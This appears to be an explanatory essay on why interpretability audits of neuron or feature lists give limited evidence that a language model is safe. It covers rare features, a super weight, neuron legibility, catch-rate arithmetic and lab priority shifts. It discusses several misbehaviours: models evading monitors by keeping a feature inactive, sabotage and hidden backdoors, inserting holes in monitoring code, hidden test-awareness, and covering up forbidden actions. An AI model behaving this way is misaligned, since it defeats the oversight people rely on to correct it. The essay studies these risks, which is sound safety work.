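Anthropic's sketch faces this difficulty because its features of high concern are meant to almost never activate in a model that is fit to deploy. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and automatic labelling needs examples of text that activates them. If a feature activates once in 10 billion tokens, a training set of a billion tokens has about a 10 percent chance of containing even one activation. Anthropic accepted that finding such features was an open problem.

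To find examples elsewhere, researchers could instruct the model to behave badly, but a well-trained model should refuse to do anything catastrophic. They could also run the model on transcripts of sabotage written by a person or another model, or learn the features from an earlier version of the model, before its safety training. All of these methods assume that the same feature will be active when the deployed model commits sabotage on its own initiative. This assumption needs testing for each feature, because in the Secret Agenda game, most of the deception-labelled latents that researchers checked stayed inactive during most of the lies.

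Features of medium concern are easier to study because harmless examples exist. A researcher can use games and role-play to find a feature for lying, then test whether it also activates when a model organism hides a backdoor in code.

Even a well-chosen feature may not be necessary for the behaviour. If ablating one feature stops sabotage in ten model organisms, then those ten models relied on it. But a deployed model might carry out sabotage through another combination of features, just as a network with two warning neurons can lose one and still give the warning. More capable models, for which this evidence matters more, will probably have more ways of doing the same thing, so the evidence may be weaker for them.

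A capable model might also learn to keep a monitored feature inactive. A simple test is to ask a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible. If newer models are better at this, an inactive "harmful plan" feature is weaker evidence that there is no harmful plan.

Feature lists are incomplete even for ordinary concepts. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest autoencoder. A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the corresponding knowledge or ability, including the ability to plan sabotage.

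### One decisive weight

A survey can cover almost all of a network and still miss what matters most if a few parts matter far more than the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Removing just one of a language model's billions of weights can destroy its ability to write text. In Llama-7B, this *super weight* is in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies the activation of one neuron. Removing it reduced accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing and raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

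An average would almost completely hide a single neuron with a large effect. Llama-7B has about 350,000 neurons. If ablating one of them raised the loss by 10 and ablating any other raised it by 0.001, the average effect would be 0.00103 and the median would be 0.001. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would include that one neuron about 0.3 percent of the time.

The super weight isn't dangerous, and it is easy to find. It produces such a large spike in activity that Yu and colleagues could identify it by running the model once on a single prompt, so a researcher who reports the largest values as well as the average would notice it. A neuron that matters only after a rare trigger would be much harder to find, because its activity and effect would look ordinary on nearly every prompt.

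### If most neurons turn out to be legible

Some recent evidence suggests that a nearly complete list of neurons may be more achievable than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most famous polysemantic neurons. In 2019 he helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, but he now writes that no later neurons read that combination.

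He instead describes a pattern he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one job and then takes on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated meanings.

Cammarata also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the improved network. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. He cautions that these figures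 depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

If this holds up, it removes much of the obstacle that worried Elhage and colleagues. But in a model with 348,160 neurons and two poles each, the remaining 2 to 4 percent is still about 14,000 to 28,000 poles, which could easily include nine that matter. A neuron with a single clear function may also contribute to harm, as a "print quality" neuron would in a model that secretly promotes a company's printers.

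It also matters which inputs the labels come from. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Cammarata's essay and a related post from Goodfire, returns to the original motive for this research, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour that appears in new and unexpected situations. It discusses the finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a language model raises the loss by only 2.9 percent. This is good evidence that a small share of activations accounts for most of the model's performance on typical text. But the loss is an average, so it would hardly change if those weak activations were essential on one prompt in a million.

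### How much a clean search should reassure

An incomplete search can still provide useful evidence. How much depends on its catch rate $s$, the probability that it would find the danger if there were one. Let $r$ be the probability that the model is dangerous before the search. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s) + (1-r)}$$

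If a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, a search that has an 80 percent catch rate and finds nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent, a large improvement even though the search can miss a danger. If only nine neurons matter, a random sample of 1,000 has a catch rate of at most 2.6 percent, so finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4.9 percent. A developer could truthfully report finding nothing dangerous in either case.

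Researchers can estimate a search's catch rate by planting faults in models and counting how many it finds, but not from the number of neurons it examines. Anthropic's sketches include a contest that does this, in which one team tries to build a misaligned model that passes the other team's tests. The 3/n rule applies here too, with n as the number of models instead of neurons. If a search finds the fault in 20 models out of 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 models with no misses.

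The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. A hidden behaviour that researchers added with a few thousand training examples may leave clearer traces than one that developed throughout training. If designers tune a search on the planted faults, it will also look better than it is. The estimate is most convincing when the faults are varied and realistic and the searchers had little chance to adapt their method to them.

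Some of the tools that do well on such tests don't label units at all, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latents still need labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

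On an auditing benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it. Agents with the tool could succeed without the model's training data, which all the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with other methods, which matters because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

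These results support using the tool to look for problems. To use it as evidence that there are none, a developer would also need to know how often it misses each kind of problem.

### The shift away from complete explanation

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from the goal that enumerative safety depends on. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) that it had replaced ambitious reverse-engineering with what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it chose projects that don't require near-complete understanding.

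One of those projects investigates single incidents. If a model adds a security hole to the code that monitors it, developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused. Google DeepMind's team describes this aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", because the investigators need evidence about one action, not about everything else the model might do. For ongoing monitoring, the team favours probes, which use little enough compute to run all the time, followed by more intensive investigation of whatever they flag.

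*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. It identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. This list is much shorter than a list of features, but it raises the same question about what is missing. The usual plan had been to base a safety case on three claims: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that it is aligned, and that outside controls would stop it. Bowman reports that this approach proved inadequate for current models.

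A few researchers still aim to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour. Testing a model on samples is limited by the 3/n rule, under which a million prompts without a disaster still allow about three disasters per million, or 3,000 in a billion uses. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a different plan at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the model, then use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. In principle, this could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. Winer presents this as a hoped-for pipeline, and several of its parts don't exist yet. It would also need far more than a label for each neuron, because the estimate depends on how the whole calculation behaves over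 a specified range of inputs.

Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey of the field, warn that interpretability can create false confidence when understanding is partial or incorrect, and that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. For a survey of neurons, this risk is greatest when coverage is high but not complete. Few people would trust a model because 3 percent of its neurons had harmless labels, but some might if the figure were 97 percent. In Gemma 3 4B, the remaining 3 percent would be more than 10,000 neurons.

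In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

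The other reasons are more urgent. Developers now catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and developers need to find out why. Methods that translate activations into text have been more tractable than explaining a model completely. Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
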